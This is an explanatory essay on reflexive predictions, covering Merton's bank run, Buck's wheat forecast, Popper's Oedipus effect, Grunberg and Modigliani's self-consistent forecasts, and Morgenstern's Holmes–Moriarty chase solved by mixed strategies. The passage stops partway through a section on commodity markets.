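# Predictions That Change What They Predict: From the Self-Fulfilling Prophecy to Performative Prediction

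## What is a prediction that changes its own outcome?

A *reflexive prediction* is a prediction whose publication changes the chance that it comes true. People hear the prediction and act on it, and their actions alter the event. The prediction is *self-fulfilling* if it comes true at least in part for this reason, and *self-defeating* if it fails at least in part for this reason. Examples include predictions about bank runs, crop prices, elections, stock markets and interest rates. Sociologists, economists and philosophers worked out most of the basic theory between the 1930s and the 1960s. In the 2020s, computer scientists took up the same problem for statistical models whose predictions guide decisions about people, who then react to those decisions.

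### Merton's bank

The sociologist Robert K. Merton explained the idea in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) with a fictional bank, the Last National. In 1932 the bank is doing well and can quickly turn much of what it owns into cash. One Wednesday its president, Cartwright Millingville, notices two dozen men from the local steel plant and mattress factory queuing at the tellers' windows, although they are not paid until Saturday. A rumour has gone round the town that the bank is insolvent (that it owes more than it owns). The growing queue frightens more depositors into joining it, and by the end of Thursday the bank has failed.

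Even a healthy bank can fail this way, without fraud or bad loans, because it lends out most of the money that people deposit and cannot repay everybody on the same day. Once enough depositors are withdrawing, it becomes sensible for the others to run too, since anyone who waits is likely to lose their savings. In this case the run made a false rumour true within two days. Merton insisted that the bank had been solvent and would have lasted many more years without the rumour.

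The story rests on a principle that Merton took from an older sociologist, W. I. Thomas: "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." The depositors act on what they believe about the bank, and their withdrawals drain its cash whether or not the belief is correct. Merton therefore defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as beginning with "a false definition of the situation", which leads people to behave in a new way that makes the false idea true. For example, a student who is sure of failing an exam spends his time worrying instead of studying, and fails. Similarly, two governments that believe war between them is inevitable arm against each other until war breaks out. Merton added that this does not happen in astronomy, since forecasts of the return of Halley's comet do not affect its orbit.

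In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, the sociologist Michael Biggs (2011) described a bank run step by step. One depositor believes that the bank is insolvent and withdraws their money. That withdrawal leads a second depositor to believe the same and withdraw too. A third has now seen two people withdraw, which is stronger evidence than the second had, and the withdrawals continue until the bank fails. Each step makes the next more likely, a pattern that engineers call positive feedback.

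Biggs also changed Merton's definition in two places. Merton required the original belief to be false, but sometimes there is no fact for it to be false about. If police attack an unruly crowd because they think it is violent, and the crowd then fights back, it is hard to say whether it was violent beforehand. Biggs therefore includes beliefs that are false *or arbitrary*, where a belief is arbitrary if a different one would have produced a different reality. If the police had thought the crowd was peaceful and held back, it would have gone home. He also requires at least some of the people involved to misread what happened. In a bank run, the depositors must come away thinking that the bank was unsound all along. Driving on the left in Britain doesn't meet this requirement. Each driver keeps left because he expects the others to, and the expectation sustains itself, but nobody is confused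 about why. Economists and philosophers mostly use a looser sense, in which the expectation only has to help bring about the outcome, so the British driver's forecast counts as self-fulfilling.

Merton used the bank story mainly as a parable about race in America. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions, saying that Black workers broke strikes. Exclusion shut those workers out of many jobs, and after the First World War thousands of them took work from employers whose staff were on strike. The unionists then cited the strikebreaking as proof that they had been right. Merton's evidence that exclusion had caused the strikebreaking was that Black strikebreakers had almost vanished from industries whose unions had since admitted Black workers.

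He told a similar story about schools, in which whites thought Black pupils inferior, spent little on their education, and took the poor results as confirmation. Biggs doubts this example because the belief in inferiority may have been a rationalization for hatred and fear. If so, whites would have underfunded the schools even without the belief, and the belief did not cause the poor results. Every claim that a prediction fulfilled itself is open to this challenge, because the claim depends on what people would have done if they had believed something else.

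### The wheat forecast and the Oedipus effect

Merton knew that a prediction could also make itself false. He named this case the "suicidal prophecy" in a footnote but did not discuss it further in his essay. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) quotes the standard example from a 1963 article by the philosopher Roger Buck. An agricultural economist predicts a glut of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. Growers believe the forecast and put much of their land to other uses. So many do this that the glut never arrives, and the price may even rise a little.

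Time (1940) reported that the publication of a crop forecast had pushed the July price of wheat in Chicago below 73 cents a bushel. This matches only the first half of Buck's story, because the winter wheat was nearly all harvested by then and its growers could no longer sow less. A forecast can defeat itself only if it reaches people while they can still change the event.

The growers and the depositors both believed what they heard and acted to protect their own money. The results differ because a depositor who expects everyone else to run should run too, while a grower who expects everyone else to plant wheat should plant something else. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, the economist Alfonso Palacio-Vera (2023) calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers" and people who do the opposite "hermits". His example of hermits is drivers who stay off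 a road because they expect a traffic jam. If enough of them hear a jam predicted, the road may be clear.

In *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as a book in 1957, the philosopher Karl Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", whether the prediction helps bring about the event or prevent it. In the Greek myth, an oracle warns King Laius that his son will kill him, so Laius abandons the baby, and other people raise him. When the grown Oedipus is told that he will kill his father and marry his mother, he flees the couple he takes for his parents. On his travels he kills a stranger, who is in fact Laius, and marries the widow. Popper explained in his autobiography, *Unended Quest*, that he chose the name because the oracle played such a large part in the events that fulfilled its prophecy. Without the warnings, Laius would have kept his son,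 and Oedipus would have recognized his father.

The name "Oedipus effect" is slightly misleading because it also covers self-defeating predictions, such as the wheat forecast, whereas the oracle's prophecy fulfilled itself. For a time Popper thought that the effect separated the social sciences from the natural ones, much as Merton had argued with his example of the comet. He later changed his mind because expectations often help to bring about what is expected in biology too, even in molecular biology.

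### Private and public predictions

Whether a reflexive prediction is correct can depend on who hears it. In *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions* (2011), the philosopher Matthew Kopec imagines an economist whose theories imply that Smith's bank will soon collapse. The theories are worthless and the bank is sound. If the economist says nothing, the bank survives and the prediction is false. If he publishes, customers rush to withdraw their savings and the bank collapses, so the same prediction, with the same wording and reasoning, is true.

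A *private prediction* is a forecast that the people it concerns never hear, and a *public prediction* is one announced to them. The economist's wheat forecast would have been right as a private prediction but was wrong as a public one. The prediction about Smith's bank was right only because it was public.

The *response function* R takes a published forecast P and returns the outcome R(P) that follows once people have heard P and acted. Palacio-Vera uses the equation p = R(P), where p is what actually happens, to sum up a 1954 model by the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani.

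Suppose the harvest price of wheat, in dollars a bushel, is always 9 minus half the price that growers expected when they planted, because growers who expect a higher price plant more, and a larger harvest lowers the price. Last year wheat sold for $10. Without a published forecast, the growers expect $10 again, plant a lot, and get 9 − 5 = $4. An economist who works this out and predicts $4 without telling anyone will be right.

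If the economist now publishes the number and every grower believes it, the growers expect a price of P, and R(P) = 9 − P/2.

| Published forecast P | What the growers do | Resulting price R(P) | Does it match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | sow little | $7 | no, $3 too low |
| $6 | sow a moderate amount | $6 | yes |
| $8 | sow a lot | $5 | no, $3 too high |

The correct private prediction, $4, is badly wrong as soon as the growers read it. Only $6 is still correct after publication. It is a *self-consistent forecast*, a value of P for which R(P) = P, which mathematicians call a *fixed point* of R. Here, P = 9 − P/2 gives P = 6. Grunberg and Modigliani proved that at least one such value exists under fairly mild conditions. To arrive at $6, the economist has to ask what the price will be after the growers have read his forecast, not what it would be if he kept silent.

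Palacio-Vera points out that the matching forecast depends on how far people believe it, so the forecaster must know this as well as everything else about the market. Suppose that half the growers in the invented market ignore the economist and go on expecting $10. If he publishes $6, the average expectation is $8 and the price comes out at $5, so the forecast that was correct when all the growers believed it is now a dollar too high. The matching forecast is now $5.20. Palacio-Vera calls these demands on the forecaster's knowledge stringent and concludes that a correct public prediction may exist without the forecaster ever discovering it.

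Merton's bank also has a response function, with only two possible forecasts. If depositors believe the published forecast, the bank fails when the forecast is failure and survives when it is survival. Both forecasts match their outcomes, so R alone gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Later models of bank runs start from this difficulty.

### Self-fulfilling is not good, and self-defeating is not mistaken

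A self-fulfilling prophecy can be harmful or benign, although "self-fulfilling" suggests success. Merton's own examples are a ruined bank, a failed exam, a war and a colour bar. The placebo effect is a benign example. Doctors have long known that patients who believe they have received a painkiller often feel less pain even when the injection was inert. Biggs describes how researchers isolate this effect. They give one group of patients a fake painkiller, leave another group untreated, and compare the pain that each group reports. Some pain goes away by itself in both groups, so any extra relief in the first group comes from the belief.

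Nor does self-fulfilment say anything for the forecaster's skill. Kopec's economist had worthless theories and a perfect result.

Often the best outcome is for a prediction to defeat itself. Econlib's *Unintended Consequences*, an encyclopedia entry on Merton's work, cites twentieth-century warnings that population growth would bring mass starvation. The warnings helped to spur research that raised farm yields, and the famine became unlikely. They are better read as *conditional forecasts*, which predict what happens if a stated condition holds, than simply as failed forecasts. Here the condition was that farming would not improve. Farming did improve, so events never tested the forecast. But a forecaster who was wrong from the start could also claim that his warning prevented a famine, and the absence of famine would not show whether he was right. The Hebrew prophet Jonah had the opposite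 problem, because his warning worked but made his prophecy look false. He announced the destruction of Nineveh, the inhabitants mended their ways, and God spared the city.

So a false prediction can come true and a sound one can fail, which makes it harder to judge forecasters by their results. Merton thought the self-fulfilling kind sustains "a reign of error", because the prophet can always cite the course of events as proof that he was right from the beginning. Kopec asks scientists whether, if Smith's bank collapses after the economist publishes, the collapse is evidence for the economist's theory.

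The forecaster's difficulty comes earlier, when the forecast is published. The growers will read the number and change their plans, and the economist wants a number that will still be right after they do. Can a published forecast stay accurate? And once the harvest is in, or the bank has failed, can anyone tell whether publishing the forecast changed the outcome?

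## Which conditions make a prediction reflexive?

A forecast can change its own outcome only if it reaches the people concerned (publicity), they believe it enough to act on it (credibility), and their actions can affect the outcome (responsive agents).

### Publicity, credibility and responsive agents

When Kopec's economist keeps his worries about Smith's bank to himself, only publicity is missing, since the customers would have believed him and could have made the bank fail. A prediction can become public without being announced. Kopec points out that a school which puts a new pupil in the reading group for poor performers has in effect predicted that she will do badly, and anyone who knows what the group is for will understand this. Publishing a theory can also be enough. In an example from Harel, anyone who believes the theory "All Sundays are rainy" can work out next Sunday's forecast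 without being told it.

Suppose the economist publishes but the customers take him for a crank. They all know the forecast, and a rush to withdraw would still ruin the bank, but nobody withdraws. The only missing condition is credibility. Harel concludes that a prediction that everybody hears and nobody believes cannot be reflexive. A theory can also be in print for years and begin to alter events only when people change their minds about it.

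People believe what they are told to varying degrees, and sometimes not at all. Biggs cites an experiment on caffeine in which the researchers gave some participants a placebo and told them so. A third of them believed they had received caffeine anyway. He also describes an operation for angina, chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart, which at first gave patients impressive relief. Surgeons later tried a sham version and found that the real operation had no physical effect. But the sham relieved pain less than the original had, and Biggs infers that an enthusiastic surgeon treating patients "for real" had strengthened their belief and so their relief.

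When the Chicago wheat forecast of 1940 was made, growers could no longer sow less, but traders could still respond. A single forecast can therefore have responsive agents in one group and none in another. The number of people who respond also matters, since three depositors withdrawing their money will not usually empty a bank. Harel requires only that enough people react to change the result, and sometimes one person is enough.

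Palacio-Vera finds that the main obstacle to a correct public prediction depends on how people react to one another. When everyone follows the crowd, as in a bank run, the main obstacle is the forecaster's credibility. If all the depositors believe him, his public prediction can be correct even where a private one could not have been. When many people go against the crowd, the main obstacle is getting the private forecast right.

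### The prestige loop

A forecaster can gain credibility from his record. When he gets something right, his prestige rises, and more people believe his next forecast and act on it. If their actions push events towards the forecast, it is more likely to come true, and his prestige rises again. The sociologist Richard Henshel called this cycle a "prestige loop", and *Social Predictions, Institutional Design and Prestige Loops*, a study of his work, treats it as his key concept. The first success may be luck. After that, the forecaster's record partly reflects his own influence, although outsiders see it as skill.

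Biggs describes a similar loop in fraudulent investment schemes. After the First World War, Charles Ponzi promised investors in Boston a 40 per cent return in 90 days, and soon raised this to 50 per cent in 45 days. He claimed to make the money by buying international postal coupons cheaply in Italy and exchanging them in America, but he never tried to do so. In such a scheme, new investors' money pays the returns promised to earlier investors, and those payments attract more investors by making the promise look sound. The belief in high returns produces high returns until the scheme runs short of new money and collapses.

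If people's reactions push events away from the forecast, prestige works against the forecaster. In the invented wheat market, suppose that growers who ignore the economist always expect $10, so that the price comes out at $4 when nobody listens to him. He publishes $4 and is right. If his success wins over a third of the growers, the average expectation drops to $8 and the price comes out at $5. If he wins over all of them, the price is $7 and his forecast is $3 too low. His accuracy lasts only as long as people ignore him. Whether influence makes a forecaster more accurate or less therefore depends on which way people react, a question that Henshel (1993) took up in *Do self-fulfilling prophecies improve or degrade predictive accuracy?*

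### Definitions based on truth and probability

Philosophers have tried to define reflexive predictions exactly, and they disagree about which of the three conditions belong in the definition. Buck, who supplied the standard wheat example, required four things in 1963:

1. The prediction would have had a different truth value (true instead of false, or the reverse) if its dissemination status, public or private, had been different.
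2. The people involved would not have held the beliefs they acted on if the status had been different.
3. They believed the prediction and acted on it, or would have done so if they had heard it.
4. Something about the status or its effects was abnormal, or at least surprised the forecaster, the person who calls the prediction reflexive, or that person's audience.

Without the fourth condition, the definition would apply to the economist who keeps silent as well as to the one who publishes, because the silent economist's prediction is false and would have been true if he had published it. Calling only the published prediction reflexive requires treating silence as normal and publication as the disturbance. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum, in *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper "Reflexive Predictions"* (1963), thought this distinction sound for the social sciences. Its weakness is that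 it depends on what somebody expected. If the economist publishes a forecast of $6 for wheat that allows for the growers' reaction, and everybody knows this, nothing about the case is surprising, even though the forecast is true only because the growers read it.

In 1973 George Romanos proposed a simpler definition that does not mention belief. He called a prediction reflexive if the way people word and spread it helps make it true or false. Mary Vetterling accepted most of this in 1976 but dropped the wording and kept only the spreading. Kopec also drops the wording, because he thinks of a prediction as the claim itself, which people can express in many ways, including without words, as the school does with its reading group.

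Romanos took "helps to make it true" to mean that spreading the prediction is sufficient to bring about the event. Kopec objects that the event might have happened anyway. If Smith's bank was going to fail regardless, the announcement did not fulfil the prediction, even if it would have been enough to cause the failure. A prediction is self-fulfilling in the strict sense only if publishing it makes it true when it would otherwise have been false.

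Even this corrected version excludes cases that involve chance. In Kopec's example, Smith and Jones are running for president. Smith leads by nine votes among decided voters, and ten undecided voters will each toss a coin. Smith loses only if all ten coins favour Jones, a chance of 1 in 1,024. An analyst then predicts on television that Jones will win, which brings out 18 more Jones voters. Now Jones loses only if all ten coins favour Smith. The prediction has raised Jones's chance of winning from 1 in 1,024 to 1,023 in 1,024, but the corrected version excludes it because it was not sufficient to make him win.

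Kopec therefore requires only that publishing the prediction change the probability of the event. He calls such predictions "weakly reflexive", although the effect can be very strong, as it is here. His definition covers far more of social life, because outcomes there nearly always involve some chance. It also raises questions about what a successful prediction proves.

In *The Significance of Self-Fulfilling Science* (2018), the philosopher Charles Lowe argued that probability is the wrong measure too. He starts from experiments that Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames published in 1981. Participants could contribute their resources to a public good, something that benefits everyone whether or not they contributed. A strong version of economic theory predicts that nobody will contribute. Most groups gave between 40 and 60 per cent of their resources, but economics graduate students gave about 20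 per cent.

Some social scientists conclude that studying the theory made the students behave more as it predicts. Others think that self-interested people are more likely to choose economics, in which case the theory may not have changed anyone's behaviour. To test the definitions, Lowe imagines an experiment in which the theory clearly has an effect. Researchers tell one group that the theory predicts people will give 0 per cent. Members of that group give 20 per cent, while people who have not heard the prediction give about 50 per cent.

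The prediction of 0 per cent is false whether or not anyone hears it, so it is not self-fulfilling in the strict sense. It barely counts on Kopec's definition, because the uninformed participants will almost certainly give something and the chance of a zero total hardly changes. Yet hearing the prediction cut contributions by more than half. Lowe calls a theory self-fulfilling if people's use of it brings the world closer to what it describes than the world would otherwise have been. Closeness is easy to measure for a percentage, but Lowe leaves open how to measure it for a whole body of economic theory, whose parts may fit the world in different ways.

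### Reacting to what the forecast says

Definitions based on dissemination may also be too broad, as an example from Harel suggests. A scientist's theory predicts how many newspaper reports about scientific articles will appear in a given period. Suppose it predicts 500, and without publication of the prediction there would be 460. The scientist publishes the prediction in a journal. Newspaper editors think their readers will find it interesting, perhaps because the scientist is well known, and 40 newspapers report on it. The total reaches 500, so publication has made the prediction true. The prediction is reflexive under the definitions of Romanos, Vetterling and Kopec, although the editors had no opinion about whether it was correct.

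His other example does not even involve editors. A scholar predicts how many articles will appear in journals that print whatever their authors submit. The prediction would have been one too high, but he publishes it in one of these journals, and his own article makes the number correct without anyone reacting to the prediction.

Harel considers the broad definitions unsuited to his purpose, which is to study how people react when they believe a prediction, but he does not call them wrong. The response function R shows the difference. If the scholar had predicted a different number, his article would still have added one to the total, so R(P) is the same for every forecast P. In the wheat market, R(P) depends on P, because growers who read a forecast of $4 sow less than growers who read one of $8. In his 2021 book *Self-Fulfilling Science*, Lowe also requires that people act in response to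 the content of the theory or prediction, which rules out both the editors and the scholar.

Harel's own definition treats reactivity as a relation between a theory, the predictions that follow from it and a set of agents who react to them. For him, a theory is self-defeating if

- an earlier prediction from it was true, and a later prediction of the same quantity was false,
- the agents believed the later prediction,
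- their belief explains how they reacted, and
- their reaction was sufficient to make that prediction false.

A self-fulfilling theory's earlier prediction is false and its later one is true. The reverse happens in the wheat case, where the economist's theory predicts the right price while he keeps it private but too low a price once the growers believe it.

The definition refers to theories because a single forecast about a single harvest cannot be true at one time and false at another, while a theory can give a correct forecast one year and an incorrect one the next. This lets Harel compare two observed results instead of asking what would have happened if nobody had heard the forecast, which no one can observe. (Whether this comparison works as a test is a separate matter.)

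Harel's definition leaves out some familiar cases. One is Merton's Last National Bank, which failed because of a rumour that nobody had derived from a theory with earlier predictions to check. Another is Kopec's election, because the broadcast changed only a probability, although Harel says that a probabilistic version of his first condition could cover weaker effects of this kind. Harel also requires people to believe the theory. Lowe thinks that people can sometimes fulfil a theory without believing it, but he admits that his examples are not typical.

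### Does the effect require human beings?

Merton held that predictions of this kind are "not found among predictions about the world of nature". In 1956 Grünbaum answered with the counterexample of a guided missile. A computer predicts that the missile will miss its target on its present course and sends it new instructions. The missile changes course and hits the target. The prediction turns out false because the computer passed it on. Grünbaum asked how this differed in principle from a government economist's forecast of a wheat glut.

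Buck replied in 1963 that only action on beliefs can make a prediction reflexive, and that the growers act on beliefs while the missile obeys orders. Grünbaum answered that he had been arguing against Merton's account, not Buck's. Buck ended by remarking that they seemed to be "engaged in a polite exercise of talking past each other". Vetterling later pointed out that Buck's definition had already excluded the missile, since it mentions only social actors.

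Harel rejects the claim that only the human sciences make reflexive predictions. He imagines a physicist who correctly calculates that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 100 days and that no existing technology can stop it. People believe the prediction, an engineer invents a way to deflect the asteroid, and it misses. The prediction came from physics, but people made it false because they believed it. The asteroid itself did not have to react to the prediction. Halley's comet seemed different to Merton because nobody was going to move it, not because it belongs to astronomy.

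Harel's real-life example is the snow leopard. Some decades ago many scientists expected it to go extinct soon, governments and conservation groups responded, and in 2017 the International Union for Conservation of Nature declared that it was no longer endangered. Harel calls this a clear case of a self-defeating theory, but it is less clear by his own definition, because he names no earlier case in which the same theory correctly forecast an extinction.

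The other claim is that the effect occurs only where humans are involved. Harel thinks this happens to be true but need not be. The effect requires agents who act on beliefs to reach their goals, and he knows of none besides humans. But he sees no reason why rational aliens, other animals, sophisticated robots or advanced AI systems could not be such agents, and he notes that philosophers already disagree about whether AI systems have agency. On this view, Grünbaum's missile would count only if it had beliefs and goals. The missile does respond to the computer's calculation, so it differs from the growers only in lacking beliefs, and the computer's prediction is false whether or not the missile counts.

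## Do people's reactions make social prediction impossible?

The Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern thought that people's reactions made prediction impossible, at least in economics. He made the case in *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("Economic Forecasting"), published in 1928. He had written it during a stay at Harvard, where the Harvard Economic Service sold forecasts based on three curves, for speculation, business and money. His objection was not limited to this method. Walter Friedman's *Fortune Tellers* (2014), a history of American forecasters, quotes his view that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure".

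### Morgenstern's chain of reactions

Some of the arguments in Morgenstern's book have nothing to do with people's reactions. According to Robert Leonard's *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and the Creation of Game Theory* (2010), Morgenstern thought that economic data were too few and too varied for probability methods, and that the business cycle was too irregular to yield more than loose laws. These objections would apply even to a forecast that was never published. Leonard adds that Morgenstern made so many different arguments against forecasting that he sometimes contradicted himself.

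The argument that people's reactions make social prediction impossible applies only to public predictions. Morgenstern expected consumers to falsify these predictions by acting on them. Astronomers don't have this problem because stars don't react to predictions, and Merton drew the same contrast 20 years later with Halley's comet.

Morgenstern argued that a forecaster who allows for people's reaction before publishing still faces a further reaction, because the corrected forecast is public too. The invented wheat market, where the price is 9 minus half the published forecast, illustrates this. A forecast of $4 would lead to a price of $7. If the economist publishes $7 instead, the growers no longer fear a glut and plant more, and the price comes out at $5.50. A forecast of $5.50 would lead to a price of $6.25. Each correction is wrong, though in this market the errors shrink. In 1954 Grunberg,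 Modigliani and the economist Herbert Simon replied that the forecaster can skip these corrections and solve directly for the forecast that comes true, which here is $6. Morgenstern's best-known example has no such forecast.

### Holmes and Moriarty

The example comes from an Arthur Conan Doyle story in which Sherlock Holmes is fleeing by train from London to Dover, where he can cross to the Continent. As his train leaves Victoria Station, he sees his enemy, Professor Moriarty, on the platform. Moriarty can hire a special train and overtake him. Holmes's train stops only at Canterbury on the way, so each man must choose between Canterbury and Dover without knowing the other's choice. If they get off at the same station, Moriarty will kill Holmes.

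Suppose that each man is clever enough to reproduce the other's reasoning:

1. Holmes plans to go to Dover, because he can escape from there.
2. Moriarty works this out and heads for Dover.
3. Holmes foresees this and decides to get off at Canterbury.
4. Moriarty foresees that too and decides to stop at Canterbury.
5. Holmes therefore stays on the train to Dover, which was his plan at the start.

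In Conan Doyle's story, Holmes gets off at Canterbury and watches Moriarty's train go by. Morgenstern objected that this shows only that Moriarty stopped reasoning one step too early. In a passage from his 1928 book, which opens Leonard's chapter *Wrestling with Complexity*, he remarked that so much thinking would lead to no action at all, or the less intelligent man would give himself up at Victoria Station because fleeing would be pointless.

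Morgenstern returned to the chase in a 1935 article, "Perfect Foresight and Economic Equilibrium". An *equilibrium* is a state in which each person's action is best for them given what they expect the others to do, and those expectations are right. Economists often assumed that people in equilibrium foresee the future perfectly, but Morgenstern argued that this assumption can contradict itself. Holmes wants to avoid the station where Moriarty gets off, and Moriarty wants to get off where Holmes does. Whichever stations they choose, one of them would switch if he foresaw the other's choice. Either man could have perfect foresight alone, but they cannot both have it.

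The response function gives the same result. Suppose somebody announces to both men that Holmes will get off at Dover. Moriarty goes to Dover, so Holmes gets off at Canterbury. If the announcement is Canterbury, Holmes goes to Dover. Neither forecast comes true, and there is no station between the two where a forecast could come true, as it did at $6.

Morgenstern called the result an "endless chain of reciprocally conjectural reactions and counter-reactions" and thought it would be worse with more than two people. He concluded that only an arbitrary decision, not knowledge, could break the chain.

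### The answer of 1944

According to MacTutor, a history of mathematics website, the 1935 article prompted the mathematician Eduard Čech to tell Morgenstern about John von Neumann's 1928 paper on zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Von Neumann had proved that in every such game between two players, each has a best strategy, provided that they may choose at random. He and Morgenstern applied this result to the chase in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944).

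They gave each outcome a value to Moriarty, which he wants to make as large as possible and Holmes as small as possible.

| | Holmes gets off at Dover | Holmes gets off at Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| **Moriarty goes to Dover** | 100 (Holmes dies) | 0 (Holmes is alive but still in England) |
| **Moriarty goes to Canterbury** | −50 (Holmes escapes abroad) | 100 (Holmes dies) |

Let *h* be the probability that Holmes goes to Dover. Moriarty's expected payoff is then 100*h* if he goes to Dover and −50*h* + 100(1 − *h*) = 100 − 150*h* if he goes to Canterbury. Moriarty will choose the station with the larger payoff, so Holmes does best to make the two equal. Setting 100*h* = 100 − 150*h* gives *h* = 0.4. Moriarty likewise wants to leave Holmes with no better station, and the same reasoning shows that Moriarty should go to Dover with probability 0.6.

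Holmes should therefore go to Dover with a probability of 40 per cent and get off at Canterbury with a probability of 60 per cent, for example by drawing one of ten cards, four of them marked Dover. Moriarty should go to Dover with a probability of 60 per cent and get off at Canterbury with a probability of 40 per cent. They meet at Dover with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and at Canterbury with the same probability, so Holmes has a 48 per cent chance of dying. He has a 16 per cent chance of reaching the Continent and a 36 per cent chance of getting off safely at Canterbury while Moriarty goes on to Dover.

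This stops the chain, because Moriarty can now know all of Holmes's reasoning without gaining from it. Either station gives him an expected payoff of 40. An analyst could publish the odds before the train left, and neither man would have a reason to change his plan. But if the analyst published a 50 per cent chance that Holmes would go to Dover, Moriarty could expect 50 there and only 25 at Canterbury. He would go to Dover, and Holmes would foresee this and go to Canterbury. So a forecast of odds can also defeat itself, unless the odds are the right ones.

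The right odds depend on the values von Neumann and Morgenstern chose for the table. If Moriarty minds an escape twice as much (−100 instead of −50), Holmes should go to Dover only one time in three, because Moriarty will guard it more often. A forecaster would have to know how much each man cares about each outcome, and trust both men to keep to the odds even though neither gains by doing so. If one man randomises correctly, both stations are equally good for the other.

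Nobody can forecast the act itself. A forecaster who knew which card Holmes had drawn could not tell Moriarty without getting Holmes killed, or tell both men without making Holmes change his mind. Michael Carter (1988), in *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*, argues that von Neumann and Morgenstern lost sight of the difference between the odds and the act. In a footnote they described Holmes as "as good as 48% dead" when his train leaves, and referred back to Morgenstern's 1928 suggestion that the journey was unnecessary. Carter objects that 48 per cent is a chance before the journey, but at the end of it Holmes is either dead or alive, so Holmes should insist on making the trip. The footnote may be a joke, but Carter's objection to the suggestion is sound, because once both men randomise, nobody can identify the loser at Victoria Station.

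Computer scientists later applied the same idea to the forecaster, who can randomise his forecasts against a world that reacts to them.

### Popper on exact prediction

Popper discussed a more general argument in *The Poverty of Historicism*, which he first published as a series of articles in 1944 and 1945. He attributed it to the historicists he was criticising, who believed that the social sciences should predict the course of history. In this argument, a social science becomes so advanced that it can produce an exact calendar of future events. The calendar could not stay secret for long, since anyone competent could work it out again. If it showed share prices rising for three days and then falling, traders would sell on the third day and prices would drop a day early. An exact and detailed calendar of social events would therefore contradict itself.

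The argument works against forecasts of exact dates, but not against a vaguer forecast that shares will fall within the week, because traders who believe that will sell, and shares will fall. Similarly, every exact forecast in the wheat market except $6 is wrong, but last year's price was $10, and no forecast between $0 and $10 can lead to a price above $9 this year. An economist who announces only that wheat will be cheaper than last year will therefore be right, whichever price in that range the growers then expect. That forecast is useful to a baker, although it doesn't tell the growers exactly what price to expect.

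Popper later developed a stronger argument of his own. In a 1950 article on indeterminism in physics, and again in the preface to the 1957 book, he argued that no predictor, whether a scientist or a machine, can predict all of its own future results. A scientist who could work out today exactly what he will discover next year would already have discovered it. A machine that tried to calculate its own next answer could finish only when it had produced that answer, which would be too late for a prediction.

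A forecaster cannot fully predict events that its own future forecasts will affect. For example, an institute that publishes a monthly wheat forecast influences the harvest price each time. To predict December's price exactly in January, it would need to know what it will publish in June, including any changes that result from improving its methods before then.

Popper thought his argument ruled out predicting history only to the extent that history depends on new knowledge. It left room for testing economic theories through conditional forecasts. For example, the institute may be unable to foresee its own June forecast but still predict quite well how growers will respond to a price of $6.

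### Arguments from computability

In 2002 the economists Roger Koppl and J. Barkley Rosser returned to the example of Holmes and Moriarty and gathered three existing mathematical results that limit what either man could calculate. They concluded that economic order must come partly from something other than calculation.

One limit on prediction comes from the theory of computability, which studies what a computer program can work out in principle. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will ever finish running. By a related result, if Moriarty reasons like a program, Holmes has no general method that is sure to predict him. This limit applies only to methods that must work for every conceivable opponent, and many particular programs and opponents are easy to predict.

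Another result concerns learning from experience. A Bayesian forecaster gives each hypothesis a probability and adjusts it as evidence comes in. The forecaster's beliefs normally settle on the truth if the list of hypotheses is short and includes the true one, but they may never settle when there are infinitely many dimensions of uncertainty. Holmes could face this problem because he has to consider what Moriarty believes, what Moriarty believes Holmes believes, and so on. The result shows that learning can fail, but not that it usually does.

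The remaining result is closest to Morgenstern's original claim. It shows that no computer can perfectly forecast an economy whose members know the computer's forecasting program. For example, suppose a program predicts whether a trader will buy or sell tomorrow. She can run her own copy tonight and then do the opposite of what it predicts. Improving the program does not help, because she can run the improved version too.

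This proof assumes that the trader has the program and its data, has enough time to run it before she acts, and wants to do the opposite of what it predicts. It also counts any error as a failure. If the forecaster has to predict only the total sales of 10,000 traders, one contrary trader can make his forecast wrong by just one trade. The proof rules out a perfect forecast of everyone, but it doesn't show how large the error must be.

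### Opponents and the public

Unlike the wheat growers, the contrary trader and Moriarty gain when a prediction about them or their opponent turns out a particular way, so a public forecast gives one side a reason to make it false. Holmes must avoid any station where Moriarty expects him, no matter how well the forecaster allows for his reactions.

The growers want to sell wheat at a profit. If the economist forecasts $6 and the price is $6, they have no reason to wish he had been wrong. Their reactions can make his forecast wrong, but only as a side effect. People who hear a warning are in much the same position. The economist Ludwig von Mises observed in *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science* that people often consult soothsayers because they want to avoid the events foretold. They may well falsify the prophecy, but only because they are trying to escape the flood or famine.

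Morgenstern applied the example of the chase to the whole economy without noting this difference. The economy does involve many more people, as he said, but most of them are not trying to outwit the forecaster, and a large crowd's reactions can be steadier than one man's decision. Share traders fit his argument better. They are not trying to prove the forecaster wrong, but each can profit by acting on the forecast before the others do. That is why Popper's calendar fails in the stock market but might last much longer in a market for bread.

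## When does a forecast exist that stays correct after it is published?

If an outcome has an upper and a lower limit and does not jump when the forecast changes slightly, at least one forecast will come true if published. Two 1954 papers proved this, Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* for a commodity market and Herbert Simon's *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* for an election. Morgenstern had raised the problem in 1928, but according to Perdomo's *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), Simon wrote that he had learned of it from the economist Friedrich Hayek.

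### A commodity market

Grunberg and Modigliani described a commodity market with a set of equations and let the suppliers' expectations depend on a published forecast. The invented wheat market has the same structure. Suppose buyers want 18 − 2p million bushels when the price is p dollars, and growers who expect a price of E dollars harvest E million bushels. The price settles where buyers want exactly the amount harvested:

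18 − 2p = E, so p = 9 − E/2.

If every grower believes the forecast, then E = P and the response function is R(P) = 9 − P/2, as before. When the forecast is $6, growers harvest 6 million bushels, and buyers will buy exactly that many at $6.

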